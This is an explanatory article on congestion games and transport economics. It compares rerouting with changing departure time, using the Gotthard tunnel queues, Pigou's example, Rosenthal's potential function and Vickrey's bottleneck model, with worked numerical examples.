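# Rerouting or changing departure time: how self-interested operators respond to congestion, and when each response pays

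## What do rerouting and shifting departure mean in a congestion game?

A congestion game is a mathematical model of operators who share roads, airspace, data links or other facilities that get slower as more operators use them. An operator is anyone who decides the route and departure time of a trip, such as a driver, an airline or a company with a fleet of vans. Game theorists and transport economists use these models to work out how self-interested operators spread over a network and how much time they lose as a result. An operator who expects congestion can reroute or shift departure. Rerouting means taking a detour, a path that would be slower without congestion. Shifting departure means keeping the original path but leaving earlier or later.

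Drivers who face a queue at the Gotthard road tunnel, on the main motorway through the Swiss Alps, can take another route or travel at another time. Shortly after 8 am on Saturday 18 July 2026, the southbound queue at the northern entrance was 20 kilometres long, with a wait of three hours and twenty minutes, according to blue News' *20-kilometer traffic jam at the northern portal of the Gotthard Tunnel* (2026). The recommended detour ran through the San Bernardino tunnel, on another motorway. Drivers could also have come later, since the queue was down to about 5 kilometres by 9 pm, according to IamExpat's *Gotthard Tunnel traffic climbs to 20km as summer holiday travel begins* (2026). On the Sunday, a 14-kilometre queue had cleared by about 8:30 pm (blue News, 2026).

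Rerouting and changing departure time both have drawbacks. In light traffic, the old road over the Gotthard pass adds only 15 minutes for drivers from Bern, according to Südostschweiz's *Gotthard gesperrt* (2026), but on a busy day a detour can have its own queue. The Swiss Federal Roads Office (ASTRA) therefore recommends the San Bernardino route only when that road has room and the trip still saves time, according to the Swiss government (Bundesrat) report *Ausweichverkehr entlang der Nord-Süd-Achsen im Alpenraum* (2024). In 2024, the touring club TCS advised drivers to travel early in the morning or late in the evening and expected normal traffic on most Tuesdays and Wednesdays in July, according to IamExpat's *TCS forecast warns of daily delays at the Gotthard this summer* (2024). ASTRA publishes similar forecasts before every holiday season, but the Bundesrat observes that many drivers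 know what is coming and queue anyway. Whether they are making a mistake depends on what they would give up by taking another route or leaving at another time, and on how many others would do the same.

### Players, resources, loads and costs

In the language of game theory the drivers are players and the stretches of road are resources. Each player chooses a set of resources, which in a road network is a path from origin to destination. The load on a resource is the number of players whose path includes it, and each resource has a cost function that turns its load into a travel time. If n_r is the load on resource r and c_r its cost function, a player on path P pays

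cost of P = sum of c_r(n_r) over all resources r in P.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) uses the same model for traffic networks, where the players are drivers, and communication networks, where they are senders of data packets. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973 and proved that each has at least one equilibrium.

At equilibrium, no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own choice. For road traffic with very many drivers, this means that all the routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route would be quicker, because otherwise some drivers would switch to the quicker route. This is Wardrop's principle, which John Wardrop stated in 1952.

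That condition does not guarantee a low total travel time. The system optimum is the assignment of players to paths with the lowest total cost, and the price of anarchy is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total cost in the system optimum. A value of 1 means that selfish choice adds nothing to the total cost. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed this measure in 1999, according to *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering* (2022).

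### Pigou's two roads

The standard example has two roads between the same two towns. The wide road takes 60 minutes however many cars are on it. The narrow road takes 60x minutes, where x is the share of drivers who choose it, so it takes 6 minutes if a tenth of them choose it and 60 if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, and it is faster as long as anyone stays off it. In equilibrium everybody takes it, and everybody needs 60 minutes. A planner who could assign the drivers would look at the average travel time,

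60x² + 60(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = ½. Half the drivers then need 30 minutes and half need 60, for an average of 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

The loss arises because drivers slow each other down but consider only their own travel time. With half the traffic on the narrow road, one more driver would get through in about 30 minutes, but would also delay the others there by a combined 30 minutes. The trip would therefore add 60 minutes to total travel time, the same as a trip on the wide road. The planner's assignment leaves nobody worse off than the equilibrium does, but it is unstable because any driver on the wide road could halve their journey by switching. In this example, taking the wide road helps only other drivers, so self-interested drivers don't take it.

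The example is named after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, though the numbers came later. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the original passage from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou gives no figures and describes two roads over which traffic would distribute itself until the "trouble" of driving a cart was equal on both. He remarks that moving a few carts might greatly help those left on one road while hardly hurting those on the other. The equal-trouble condition is now called Wardrop's principle, after Wardrop, who stated it three decades later. McDonald shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a mistaken claim about industries with diminishing returns, rather than to analyse traffic, and that he dropped them from the second edition. Transport economists took up the example again in the 1950s.

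Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that 4/3 is the worst possible ratio on any network, however large, if there are very many small drivers and each road's travel time is affine, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the load. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) reports this result and notes that the ratio can grow without bound if travel time rises more steeply with load. Suppose the narrow road takes 60x^d minutes for some large power d. If a small fraction of drivers stayed off it, the rest would get through almost instantly, but in equilibrium all drivers take it and need the full hour. Measured losses look smaller. The same paper cites an upper estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22.

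Pigou's model is nonatomic, meaning that it has so many drivers that no single one affects the travel time. An atomic model has finitely many players, and each, in the words of *Selfish Routing on Dynamic Flows* (2015), "controls a significant amount of the overall flow". The difference matters if Pigou's roads carry only two cars and the narrow road takes 30 minutes for one car and 60 for two. Both cars on the narrow road is an equilibrium, with a total of 120 minutes, because a driver who switched to the wide road would still need 60. One car on each road is also an equilibrium, with a total of 90 minutes, because the driver on the wide road would gain nothing by switching. Selfish play can lead to either outcome, so the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium.

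Sakos (2025), in *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*, proves that with affine costs, the bound of 4/3 for nonatomic games rises to 5/2 for atomic games in which every player controls one unit of traffic. But it can also help when one player controls more of the traffic. A company that ran all the cars on Pigou's roads would bear every delay its cars caused each other, so it would send half of them the long way round. Airlines and vehicle fleets fall between that company and the lone driver.

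### Adding a clock

Pigou's example is a static model, in which each road has a single load x that counts every driver equally, whatever time they set out. Such a model can represent rerouting, because a driver who takes the detour moves load from one set of resources to another. It cannot represent a change of departure time, because a holidaymaker who drives through the Gotthard at nine in the evening instead of eight in the morning still uses the same tunnel, leaving the loads and everyone's cost unchanged.

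One remedy is to let the load depend on when players cross a road. *Dynamic network congestion games* (2020) describes earlier work of this kind, in which every road takes a fixed time to cross and the cost of using it depends on who else is there at the time. (The "dynamic" in the title refers instead to players choosing their path step by step as they watch the others.) In effect, the tunnel at eight and the tunnel at nine become two different resources, so leaving an hour later is another way to switch resources.

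In a traffic jam, cars that have not got through by nine are still waiting, ahead of those that planned to arrive then. Treating each hour separately leaves out this carry-over, which is the main feature of a jam. The economist William Vickrey built the bottleneck model around it in 1969. A bottleneck is a point that passes at most a fixed number of users per unit of time, called its capacity. Any excess users wait in a first-come, first-served queue. The queueing delay is the time a user spends in that queue, on top of the travel time on an empty path.

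The Gotthard comes close to the textbook case because traffic lights meter the entrance. They admit at most 1,000 car units an hour in each direction, with a lorry or coach counting as three, according to ASTRA's *Optimierung des Verkehrsablaufs auf der Nord-Süd-Achse (Nationalstrassen, Gotthard und San Bernardino)* (2024). The limit is for safety; in theory a tunnel of this type could carry about 1,450 vehicles an hour. Queueing delay is the length of the queue divided by the capacity, so if the lights were admitting the maximum, a driver facing a wait of three hours and twenty minutes had some 3,300 car units ahead. Drivers further back did not affect that wait, whereas on Pigou's narrow road every driver slows all the others.

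### The cost of arriving at the wrong time

If queueing were all that mattered, drivers would simply travel in the middle of the night. Most of them do not, because they want to be somewhere at a certain hour. Schedule cost is the cost of arriving earlier or later than that. The usual way to write it uses three prices per unit of time: α for travelling, β for arriving early and γ for arriving late. A trip then costs

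α × (travel time, including any queueing delay) + β × (time early) + γ × (time late),

where at least one of the last two terms is zero, since nobody is early and late at once.

These prices put the two responses on a common scale. A detour costs α for each extra minute on the road, while a shift in departure costs β or γ for each minute it moves the arrival away from the preferred time. Either can be worthwhile if it saves enough queueing, which also costs α a minute. A driver who takes a longer road without leaving earlier may also arrive late and pay γ as well as α.

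Small (2015), in *The Bottleneck Model*, gives the approximate ratios that most numerical work relies on, β/α = 0.5 and γ/α = 2. At these ratios, arriving an hour early is as bad as half an hour of driving or queueing, and arriving an hour late is as bad as two hours. The bottleneck model has an equilibrium only if β is smaller than α, which means that a traveller would rather spend a spare minute at the destination than in the queue.

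The evidence behind these ratios is thin. They come from Small's 1982 estimates, which Small describes as one of only a few sets. *The importance of being early*, which uses travel surveys from six metropolitan regions and freeway data from the Twin Cities in Minnesota, supports the finding that being early is less burdensome than being late. There is less agreement on the size of β. Wilson (1989), in *Scheduling Costs and the Value of Travel Time*, found that workers in Singapore minded moving the start of work away from the peak about as much as lengthening the trip by the same number of minutes. That would make shifting twice as burdensome, relative to travel, as Small's ratio for earliness implies. The two figures may not conflict, though, because Wilson measured a change in the working day itself rather than early arrival for a fixed start. All of these estimates concern commuters. A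 family on its way to Italy may not much mind whether it arrives at four or at seven, in which case its β and γ would be low and starting later would be little burden.

Most versions of the model also give every traveller the same preferred arrival time, an assumption that Small finds odd. Even people who all start work at nine would want to pass the bottleneck at different times if their offices were different distances beyond it. Vickrey's original model used a range of preferred times, and later versions use a single time mainly because it makes the mathematics easier.

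Many papers call the gap between actual and preferred arrival "schedule delay" even when the traveller is early; *The Morning Commute for Nonidentical Travelers* and *Schedule Delay and Departure Time Decisions in a Deterministic Model* both use the term. "Arrival" and "departure" are more confusing because their meanings vary between papers. Economists usually apply them to the whole trip, so a driver departs from home and arrives at work. Other authors apply them to the bottleneck, where a driver arrives at the back of the queue and later departs from the front. Small warns that, because simple models ignore the driving time before and after the bottleneck, papers can use "departure" and "arrival" for the same moment. For a driver who joined the Gotthard queue at 8:00 that Saturday and waited three hours and twenty minutes, the "arrival time" is 11:20 in the first usage and 8:00 in the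 second. From here on, both words refer to the whole trip.

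## How does the simplest game with both responses work?

The simplest game with both responses divides time into slots and treats each pair of route and slot as a separate resource. Each operator picks one pair, and its cost depends only on how many operators pick the same pair. The theory of ordinary congestion games therefore covers both rerouting and changing departure time.

Suppose ten operators want to use a direct road, and each has three options:

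- travel now, at a cost equal to the number of operators who travel now;
- take the same road one slot later, at a cost of 3 plus the number who do that, where the 3 is the schedule cost of arriving late;
- take a detour, which costs 6 and never gets crowded.

If all ten travel now, each incurs a penalty of 10, and any one of them could reduce it to 4 by waiting or to 6 by taking the detour. But each operator who leaves the current slot makes it more attractive to the rest and may make the later slot less attractive, so it isn't obvious that the switching ever stops.

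### Rosenthal's potential function

Rosenthal's proof that it does stop uses a single number, the potential, which summarises the whole arrangement of operators:

Φ = sum over all resources r of [c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)].

The potential is the sum of the costs that users would face at the moment of joining if they joined each resource one by one. With all ten operators on the direct road now, the potential is 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

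When one operator switches from resource r to resource q, it stops incurring c_r(n_r) and instead incurs c_q(n_q + 1), because it has added itself to the load on q. The potential loses the first term and gains the second, and its other terms stay the same, so the operator's saving exactly equals the fall in the potential. If the options are paths made up of several roads, the same calculation applies to every road that the operator leaves or joins.

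In the example, the first operator to leave the crowded slot waits, which cuts its cost from 10 to 4 and the potential from 55 to 49. A second also waits, cutting its cost from 9 to 5 and the potential to 45, and a third does the same, cutting its cost from 8 to 6 and the potential to 43. Waiting wouldn't help a fourth operator, whose cost would stay at 7, so it takes the detour, which lowers its cost to 6 and the potential to 42. Six operators stay in the crowded slot, three wait and one takes the detour. Each has a cost of 6, and none can lower it by switching.

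The general proof also relies on the number of possible arrangements being finite. Ten operators with three options each, for example, have 3^10 = 59,049. Every improvement lowers the potential, so no arrangement can occur twice, and the improvements must eventually stop. They stop only when no operator wants to switch, which is an equilibrium. It is called a pure equilibrium because every operator settles on one option instead of choosing at random.

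The operators stop after at most 43 switches, far fewer than 59,049. All costs are whole numbers, so each improvement lowers the potential by at least 1, and the potential is never above 85 (all ten wait) or below 42. More generally, when each player uses a single resource, the number of improvements grows no faster than a power of the size of the game. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) restates this result from Ieong and colleagues. When players combine several resources, the improvements still end, but *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) points out that the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of players.

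The proof also requires operators to switch one at a time. If all ten see that waiting would have a cost of only 4 and they all wait at once, each has a cost of 13. If they then all see that the direct road is empty, they return to it at a cost of 10 each, and they can alternate like this forever.

### Four equilibria and the optimum

With ten operators, the game has four sets of equilibrium loads. The table lists them, followed by the two sets with the lowest total cost.

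| Now | Later | Detour | Cost of each option | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 60 | 42 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 6, 5, 6 | 58 | 42 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5, 6, 6 | 55 | 42 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5, 5, 6 | 53 | 42 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 3, 5, 6 | 49 | 45 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3, 4, 6 | 49 | 46 |

The equilibria differ because some operators are indifferent between their options. When six operators travel now, three wait and one takes the detour, an operator who travels now has a cost of 6 and would have the same cost on the detour. If it moved there, the other five in its slot would each save 1, and the total cost would fall from 60 to 55. If one of the three who wait then moved to the detour, the total would fall to 53. Neither operator would gain or lose by moving, so neither has a reason to move or to refuse a request to.

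The starting point can determine which equilibrium the operators reach. When all ten begin on the direct road and each mover picks its best option, six stay there and the total is 58 or 60. When all ten begin on the detour, they switch to the direct road only while they gain by switching, and they always stop at loads of 5, 2 and 3, the equilibrium with the lowest total.

In the worst equilibrium everybody has a cost of 6, the same as if the direct road did not exist and all ten took the detour. The price of anarchy is 60/49, or about 1.22, well below the ceiling of 5/2 for atomic games with affine costs. In the optimum, five or six operators take the detour, compared with only one to three in the equilibria. The number who wait is similar, at one or two in the optimum and two or three in equilibrium. A fourth operator travelling now on the direct road would have a cost of only 4, but would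 also raise the cost of each of the other three by 1. That would add 7 to the total, whereas taking the detour would add 6. Waiting also raises costs for others in the later slot. Only the detour leaves other operators' costs unchanged, but self-interested operators don't take that into account when choosing.

The potential can fall while the total cost rises. Starting from loads of 3, 2 and 5, an operator who leaves the detour to travel now saves 2, so the potential falls from 45 to 43, but the total cost rises from 49 to 50.

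### Penalties that differ between operators

So far every operator loses 3 by waiting, but a family on holiday might lose almost nothing and a van with a delivery window might lose 10. Rosenthal's argument still holds with such differences, as long as each operator's penalty does not depend on what the others do. To show this, we can give every operator a private resource for each option, which nobody else can use and which adds that operator's penalty for the option. The game is then still an ordinary congestion game, with more resources. The potential gains one extra term per operator, equal to the penalty for its chosen option, and when an operator switches, its term changes by exactly as much as its penalty.

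Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues (2007) write out this potential in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Constants* for games in which each player picks one resource. They also allow a personal constant to multiply the crowding cost instead of adding to it. In that case, the potential still falls whenever a player lowers their own cost by switching resources, but not necessarily by the same amount.

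The schedule costs of the bottleneck model fit this pattern if the chosen slot fixes the arrival time. Each operator then has a fixed schedule cost for each slot, even if operators differ in preferred arrival time, β and γ. They can also differ in their value of travel time, α. Dividing all of an operator's costs by its own α doesn't change its preferences, and leaves a crowding cost that is the same for everyone plus a personal constant. A detour whose length differs between operators adds another such constant.

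When penalties differ, who waits matters as well as how many. Su, Mehr and Sastry (2026), in *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations*, study a nonatomic game in which travellers value several destinations differently, with air taxis as one application. They prove that cut-off values divide the travellers among the destinations in every equilibrium. If the destinations stand for arrival slots, the operators who wait are those who lose least by waiting. With ten operators, the sorting is only approximate because each operator's presence changes the loads.

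The argument fails when operators react to crowding in different ways. *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions* (Milchtaich, 1996) gives an example in which two players' moves form a cycle. The players could be a car driver and a haulier choosing among roads A, B and C. The driver likes A best when it is empty and least when it is shared, and prefers B to C. The haulier likes B best when it is empty and least when it is shared, and prefers A to C. The driver starts on C and the haulier on B. The driver moves to B, so the haulier moves to C. The driver then moves to A, which is empty, and the haulier follows. The driver moves to C, and the haulier returns to B, which restores the starting position. Each of the six moves benefits the player who makes it. The game still has an equilibrium, with the driver on A and the haulier on B. Milchtaich proved that a pure equilibrium always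 exists when each player uses one resource and never benefits from sharing it, however much the players' reactions to crowding differ.

Differences in size, such as a lorry counting as three cars at the Gotthard, can be worse. In *Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences*, Milchtaich (2009) constructs a game with no pure equilibrium, in which eight players share five resources and differ in both size and fixed penalties. The example requires nonlinear crowding costs. If crowding costs are linear, as they are for the ten operators, a version of the potential still exists, and operators of any size still reach an equilibrium.

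### A full slot and a full detour

Suppose three more users, perhaps commuters, always travel in the later slot. An operator who waits alone then has a cost of 3 + 4 = 7, which is more than the cost of the detour, so nobody waits. Five or six of the original ten still travel now, and the other four or five take the detour.

The operators mind lateness as little as before, and the direct road is just as crowded. The only change is that there are now commuters in the later slot, each taking the place of one operator who would otherwise have waited. One or two operators wait when there is one commuter, and at most one waits when there are two.

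A busy detour has the opposite effect. If the three commuters are absent and other traffic raises the cost of the detour from 6 to 8, no operator takes it. Six or seven operators travel now, and the other three or four wait. With both the commuters and the busy detour, each operator's cost is 7 or 8, compared with 5 or 6 in the original game.

Delaying departure helps only if a later period has spare capacity, and a detour helps only if another route does. An operator who looks only at the current queue on the direct road cannot tell which to choose, because the queue may be equally long in both cases.

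### Choosing a day instead of a slot

*Spatio-temporal Control for Dynamic Routing Games* (Hanawal, Altman and colleagues, 2012) describes a model of the same type with many slots and no detour. A fixed amount of traffic crosses a shared link within T days. Traveling on day i has a cost of f(x_i) + i, where x_i is the traffic on that day, f is the cost of congestion and i is the cost of the delay. The paper also notes that a routing game over T days can often be turned into a static one by making T copies of the network, one for each day, and connecting them at the origin and the destination, which is the route-and-slot construction on a larger scale.

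In the nonatomic version, every day that carries traffic has the same cost per traveller in equilibrium. Later days have a larger delay cost, so they must carry less traffic, and after some day nobody travels. With ten units of traffic and a congestion cost equal to the day's traffic, the equilibrium loads are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each unit's congestion and delay costs add up to 5, for a total of 50. The lowest possible total is about 47.3, which requires spreading the traffic over six days, but self-interested travellers bunch in the earliest days.

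Adding a detour with a cost of 4 to this example shows how the two responses compete. The loads on the direct link become 3, 2 and 1, the remaining four units take the detour, and everyone's cost is 4. The detour limits the cost that anyone will accept, and therefore how many days anyone will wait.

Hanawal and colleagues also consider N companies that can each divide their traffic between days. If the companies are equally large and the total traffic is fixed, then the more companies there are, the fewer days they use. A single company uses the most days, since it bears the whole cost of its own bunching. For a congestion cost of the form ax^p + b, they show that the price of anarchy is at most

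((1 + p)/(1 + p/N))^(1 + 1/p).

This bound equals 1 for a single company, as it should, but it is loose for many companies. It tends to 4 as N grows and p approaches 1, although Roughgarden and Tardos's theorem limits the ratio to 4/3 when the cost is affine and the users are very small.

In all of these cases, the later days are empty until somebody postpones a trip. Hanawal and colleagues also analyse a link where a new company arrives every day with a fixed amount of traffic and can hold part of it back until the next day if it pays for storage. Suppose each company has 10 units and can hold back 2, storage costs 4 per unit, and each unit also has a congestion cost equal to the traffic on its day. If every company sends all its traffic on the day it arrives, each has a cost of 10 × 10 = 100. If only one company holds back 2 units, its cost is 8 × 8 = 64 on its first day, 2 × 12 = 24 on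 the next and 8 for storage, or 96 in total. It gains because its own units slow each other down less.

The other companies can make the same calculation. Once all of them hold back 2 units, the link again carries 10 a day, 8 new and 2 left from the day before. Every company pays 108. A company that went back to sending everything at once would pay 120, because the previous company's 2 units would still be on the link that day. The link is exactly as crowded as when nobody delayed, but the companies now also pay for storage. Hanawal and colleagues find that in their model, universal postponement is an equilibrium whenever storing a unit costs no more than the congestion cost per unit on a normal day.

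### Traffic left over from the previous slot

Neither the slot model nor the day model includes traffic jams that carry over from one period to the next. If the direct road could pass only four operators per slot, two of the six who set out now would still be on it in the next slot, ahead of the three who waited.

A strict limit on each slot does not fix the model. Su and colleagues show that their game always has an equilibrium when capacities never bind but may have none when they do. Each traveller is too small a share of the traffic to overfill a slot alone, so travellers outside a full slot may still want to join it, even though it cannot hold them all.

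In a queue, an operator chooses when to leave but not when to arrive, so its schedule cost depends on when others leave and is no longer a fixed penalty. Rosenthal's argument does not apply in that case. Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo (2024) point out in *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* that a departure-time game with individual vehicles in a queue need not have a pure equilibrium.

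## When does one operator gain by taking a detour, and when by changing departure time?

One van among thousands of vehicles barely changes the queue it joins, so its operator can treat the queue as fixed and look for the best option. Yang, Giardina and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Scheduling Preferences in Dynamic Departure Time Models*, consider this a reasonable assumption in large road networks. The value of a detour then depends on how long the wait is, while the value of leaving earlier or later depends on how fast the wait is changing.

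Suppose λ vehicles a minute join the queue at a bottleneck with capacity s. While the queue lasts, s vehicles a minute get through, so the queue grows by λ − s vehicles a minute. Each extra vehicle adds 1/s minutes to the wait of the next driver to join. The queueing delay w therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = λ/s − 1.

Suppose a bottleneck has a capacity of 50 vehicles a minute, and 75 a minute arrive for 40 minutes, followed by 25 a minute. During the surge, the wait grows by half a minute every minute, peaking at 20 minutes with 1,000 vehicles in line. It then shrinks at the same rate and is gone by minute 80. Driving time on the direct road is the same at every hour, so it can be ignored, and a driver who leaves at minute 40 arrives at minute 60.

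### The detour depends on the length of the wait

If an empty detour takes D minutes longer than the direct road without a queue, an operator about to leave should take it when the wait w is greater than D. If the detour is 12 minutes longer, the operator should take it when leaving between minutes 24 and 56. Whether the queue is growing or shrinking doesn't matter. The wait is 15 minutes both at minute 30, when the queue is growing, and at minute 50, when it is shrinking, so the detour saves 3 minutes at either time.

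Schedule costs don't change the test as long as β is smaller than α. A late operator who saves 3 minutes on the road is also 3 minutes less late, and gains 3(α + γ). An early operator who makes the same saving arrives 3 minutes earlier still, and gains 3(α − β). If β were larger than α, an early operator would refuse a quicker road even if it were free.

The test assumes that a minute on the detour costs the operator the same as a minute in the queue. If a minute on the detour costs more, the wait must exceed D by some margin before the detour is worthwhile. This difference matters for an aircraft that can wait on the ground instead of flying further.

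### The departure time depends on how the wait is changing

An operator that leaves one minute later has λ more vehicles ahead of it, and these take λ/s minutes to get through the bottleneck. It therefore arrives λ/s minutes later. Since it also left one minute later, its time in the queue changes by λ/s − 1 minutes.

For an operator who would arrive early, the change in cost is

α(λ/s − 1) − β(λ/s),

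which is negative when λ/s is below α/(α − β). For an operator who would arrive late, the change is

α(λ/s − 1) + γ(λ/s),

which is negative when λ/s is below α/(α + γ). Below these values it pays to leave slightly later, and above them it pays to leave slightly earlier.

The value is always above 1 for early arrivers and below 1 for late arrivers. An early arriver who faces a shrinking queue should therefore always leave later, since that reduces both the time in the queue and the idle time at the destination. A late arriver who faces a growing queue should always leave earlier. An early arriver who faces a growing queue, or a late arriver who faces a shrinking one, has to weigh queueing against punctuality.

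With the usual ratios of β/α = 0.5 and γ/α = 2, the two values are 2 and 1/3. An operator who would arrive exactly on time gains by leaving earlier only if the inflow is more than twice the capacity, and by leaving later only if it is less than a third of the capacity. Yang and colleagues quote slightly higher ratios, 0.61 and 2.38, which Small estimated in 1987 from survey data on 527 American commuters. With those ratios, the range in which this operator gains nothing by changing departure time would be wider, from about 0.3 to 2.6 times capacity.

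Small uses the same balance in reverse to work out the queue when every driver has already chosen the best departure time. The wait first grows by β/(α − β) minutes for each minute later a driver departs, then shrinks by γ/(α + γ) minutes. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* gives the matching departure rates, which are the two threshold values multiplied by the capacity.

By the formulas in that textbook, *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), drivers heading for a bottleneck that passes 50 vehicles a minute would first leave at a rate of 100 a minute, then at about 17 a minute.

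In the example, the inflow is 1.5 times capacity during the surge and half of capacity afterwards. With α = 1, all costs are in minutes of travel time. Suppose a late operator can leave at minute 40 or wait until minute 50. Waiting cuts the time in the queue from 20 minutes to 15 but makes the operator arrive 5 minutes later. With γ = 2, the extra lateness costs 10, so the operator loses 5 by waiting. With γ = 0.2, it costs 1, so the operator gains 4. The queue and the saving from the detour are the same in both cases.

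Early arrivers differ in the same way during the surge. Leaving at minute 20 instead of minute 10 adds 5 minutes of queueing and moves the arrival 15 minutes closer to the preferred time. The operator gains 2.5 if β is 0.5 but loses 2 if β is 0.2.

### Comparing the two responses

An operator who can plan ahead may change both route and departure time. *Dynamic Model of Peak Period Traffic Congestion with Elastic Arrival Rates* (Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kanaroglou, 1986) describes travellers who choose jointly between two parallel routes and many departure times. The table applies this joint choice to an operator who wants to arrive at minute 60 and has β = 0.5.

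| Leaves at minute | Road | Queue or extra driving | Arrives at minute | Cost if γ = 2 | Cost if γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | direct | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | direct | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | direct | 10 | 70 | 30 | 12 |
| 80 | direct | 0 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| 40 | detour | 12 | 52 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | detour | 12 | 60 | 12 | 12 |

With γ = 2, the operator does best by taking the detour and leaving at minute 48. The detour alone saves 4, and leaving 8 minutes later saves another 4 because the operator no longer arrives early. With γ = 0.2, the operator does best by staying on the direct road and leaving when the queue has gone.

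Arriving at minute 80 carries a penalty of 20γ, which is less than the 20 minutes of queueing whenever γ is below 1. It is better than the detour only if γ is below 0.6. An operator with a γ of 0.8 would therefore gain by delaying, but would gain more by taking the detour.

### Long delays can pay when short ones don't

The timing test compares neighbouring departure times. If the operator instead wants to arrive at minute 45, it can leave at minute 30 and queue for 15 minutes. The queue is still growing at minute 30, so by this test the operator should not leave later, even if γ is only 0.2. Leaving at minute 40 would raise the cost from 15 to 23.

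But if the operator waits until minute 80, it has no queue and is 35 minutes late, at a cost of 7. The first 10 minutes of delay add 8 to its cost, and the next 40 subtract 16. The detour costs 12, so the long delay is the best of the three options, even though every short delay raises the cost. To judge a long shift, the operator has to add up the gains and losses over its whole length or, more simply, compare the total cost at both ends.

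Yang and colleagues show how to find the best time in general. For a queue that rises smoothly to a single peak and then falls, they show that a traveller's cost has at most three local minima: one early, one on time and one late. A traveller who checks only small changes can therefore miss the best of them. Around the peak, there may be one range of preferred arrival times for which arriving early is better, and another for which arriving late is better. Anyone in the late range does best to arrive at its end. In the example, with γ = 0.2, that range runs from minute 30 to minute 80, so everyone in it who comes late does best to arrive at minute 80.

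The two ranges can overlap. If β is also 0.2, operators who want to arrive before minute 40 do best to travel just before the surge, and those who want to arrive after minute 40 do best to wait until it is over. None of them has a cost above 8, so none should take the detour, even though it would be 8 minutes faster than the queue at its peak. The ranges shrink as β and γ rise, and disappear for operators who value punctuality enough.

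### Which part of the queue the detour avoids

The detour test includes only the queue beyond the turn-off, because a detour can't recover time already spent queueing. If the stretch between the turn-off and the bottleneck in the example has room for 500 vehicles, it never holds more than 10 minutes of queueing. A driver who reaches the turn-off after a long wait would then lose time by taking a detour that is 12 minutes longer, even at the peak.

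*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* describes an extreme case, known as Daganzo's paradox. A short road takes 7 minutes without a queue and a long road takes 10. Twenty vehicles a minute arrive at the fork, but a bottleneck on the short road lets through only 10 a minute. The first 60 drivers take the short road. By then the queue there adds 3 minutes, and later drivers divide between the two roads so that both take 10 minutes.

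Now suppose engineers widen the bottleneck so that it passes 15 vehicles a minute. The queue would have to reach 60 vehicles before the long road was as fast as the short one, but the short road has space for only 50. The short road never takes more than 9 minutes and 20 seconds from the fork, so every driver chooses it, and the queue before the fork grows for as long as traffic keeps coming. Drivers would wait less if some of them took the long road, but no driver at the fork gains by taking it.

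The space a queue takes up also affects how long an operator has to delay departure. Daganzo and Lin (1993), in *The Spatial Evolution of Queues During the Morning Commute*, model a motorway with many on-ramps leading into a city. The ramps nearest the city clear first, and drivers further out have to wait until they do. Models that treat the queue as a single point, as the example does, predict the opposite order. On such a road, an operator who joins far from the city may need to delay much longer than a point-queue model suggests.

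The detour can also have its own queue, and the operator must add that delay to the detour's extra length. In the example, a 5-minute queue on the detour would narrow the window to departures between minutes 34 and 46, and an 8-minute queue would eliminate it.

### Queues that change on the way

Only the vehicles ahead affect a driver's wait, so an operator can apply the detour test without a forecast if the queue begins at the turn-off, but needs one if the bottleneck is further away.

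Suppose the bottleneck in the example is 30 minutes' drive beyond the turn-off. A driver who passes the turn-off at minute 10 hears of a 5-minute wait, stays on the direct road and meets a 20-minute wait at minute 40. A driver who passes the turn-off at minute 40 hears of a 20-minute wait and takes the detour, although the wait would have fallen to 5 minutes by the time they reached the bottleneck. The first driver would have done better to take the detour, and the second to stay on the direct road.

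*Dynamic Flows with Adaptive Route Choice* (2018) studies drivers who behave this way, choosing again at every junction based on current queues. *Machine-Learned Prediction Equilibrium for Dynamic Traffic Assignment* (2021) calls this rule "short-sighted" because it amounts to predicting that every queue will keep its present length. Its model lets drivers use other predictions instead, including ones from machine learning. Daganzo and Lin had already found that drivers who don't anticipate how queues will develop produce unrealistic traffic patterns.

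Changing departure time always requires a forecast, and an error can raise the operator's cost sharply. The operator with γ = 0.2 who wants to arrive at minute 60 plans to leave at minute 80, at a cost of 4. If the surge lasts 60 minutes instead of 40, the operator still waits 20 minutes and arrives 40 minutes late, at a cost of 28. An empty detour would have cost 12 whatever happened on the direct road. An operator who can watch the queue from home could wait a little longer or switch to the detour at minute 80, but would already be late by then.

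### When others do the same

Both tests take everyone else's behaviour as given. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 drivers in the surge, spread evenly over it, all leave at minute 80 instead. This mostly helps the drivers who don't postpone their trips. The queue from the surge now peaks at only 10 minutes and is gone by minute 60, so a driver who wants to arrive at minute 60 can leave then and be on time without queueing. The last of the 500 waits 10 minutes.

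Detours can go wrong in the same way. Small cites 1991 work by Hani Mahmassani and R. Jayakrishnan in which so many drivers switch to the less crowded route that it becomes more crowded than the one they left. Small adds that partial traffic information can therefore do harm, while full information is beneficial.

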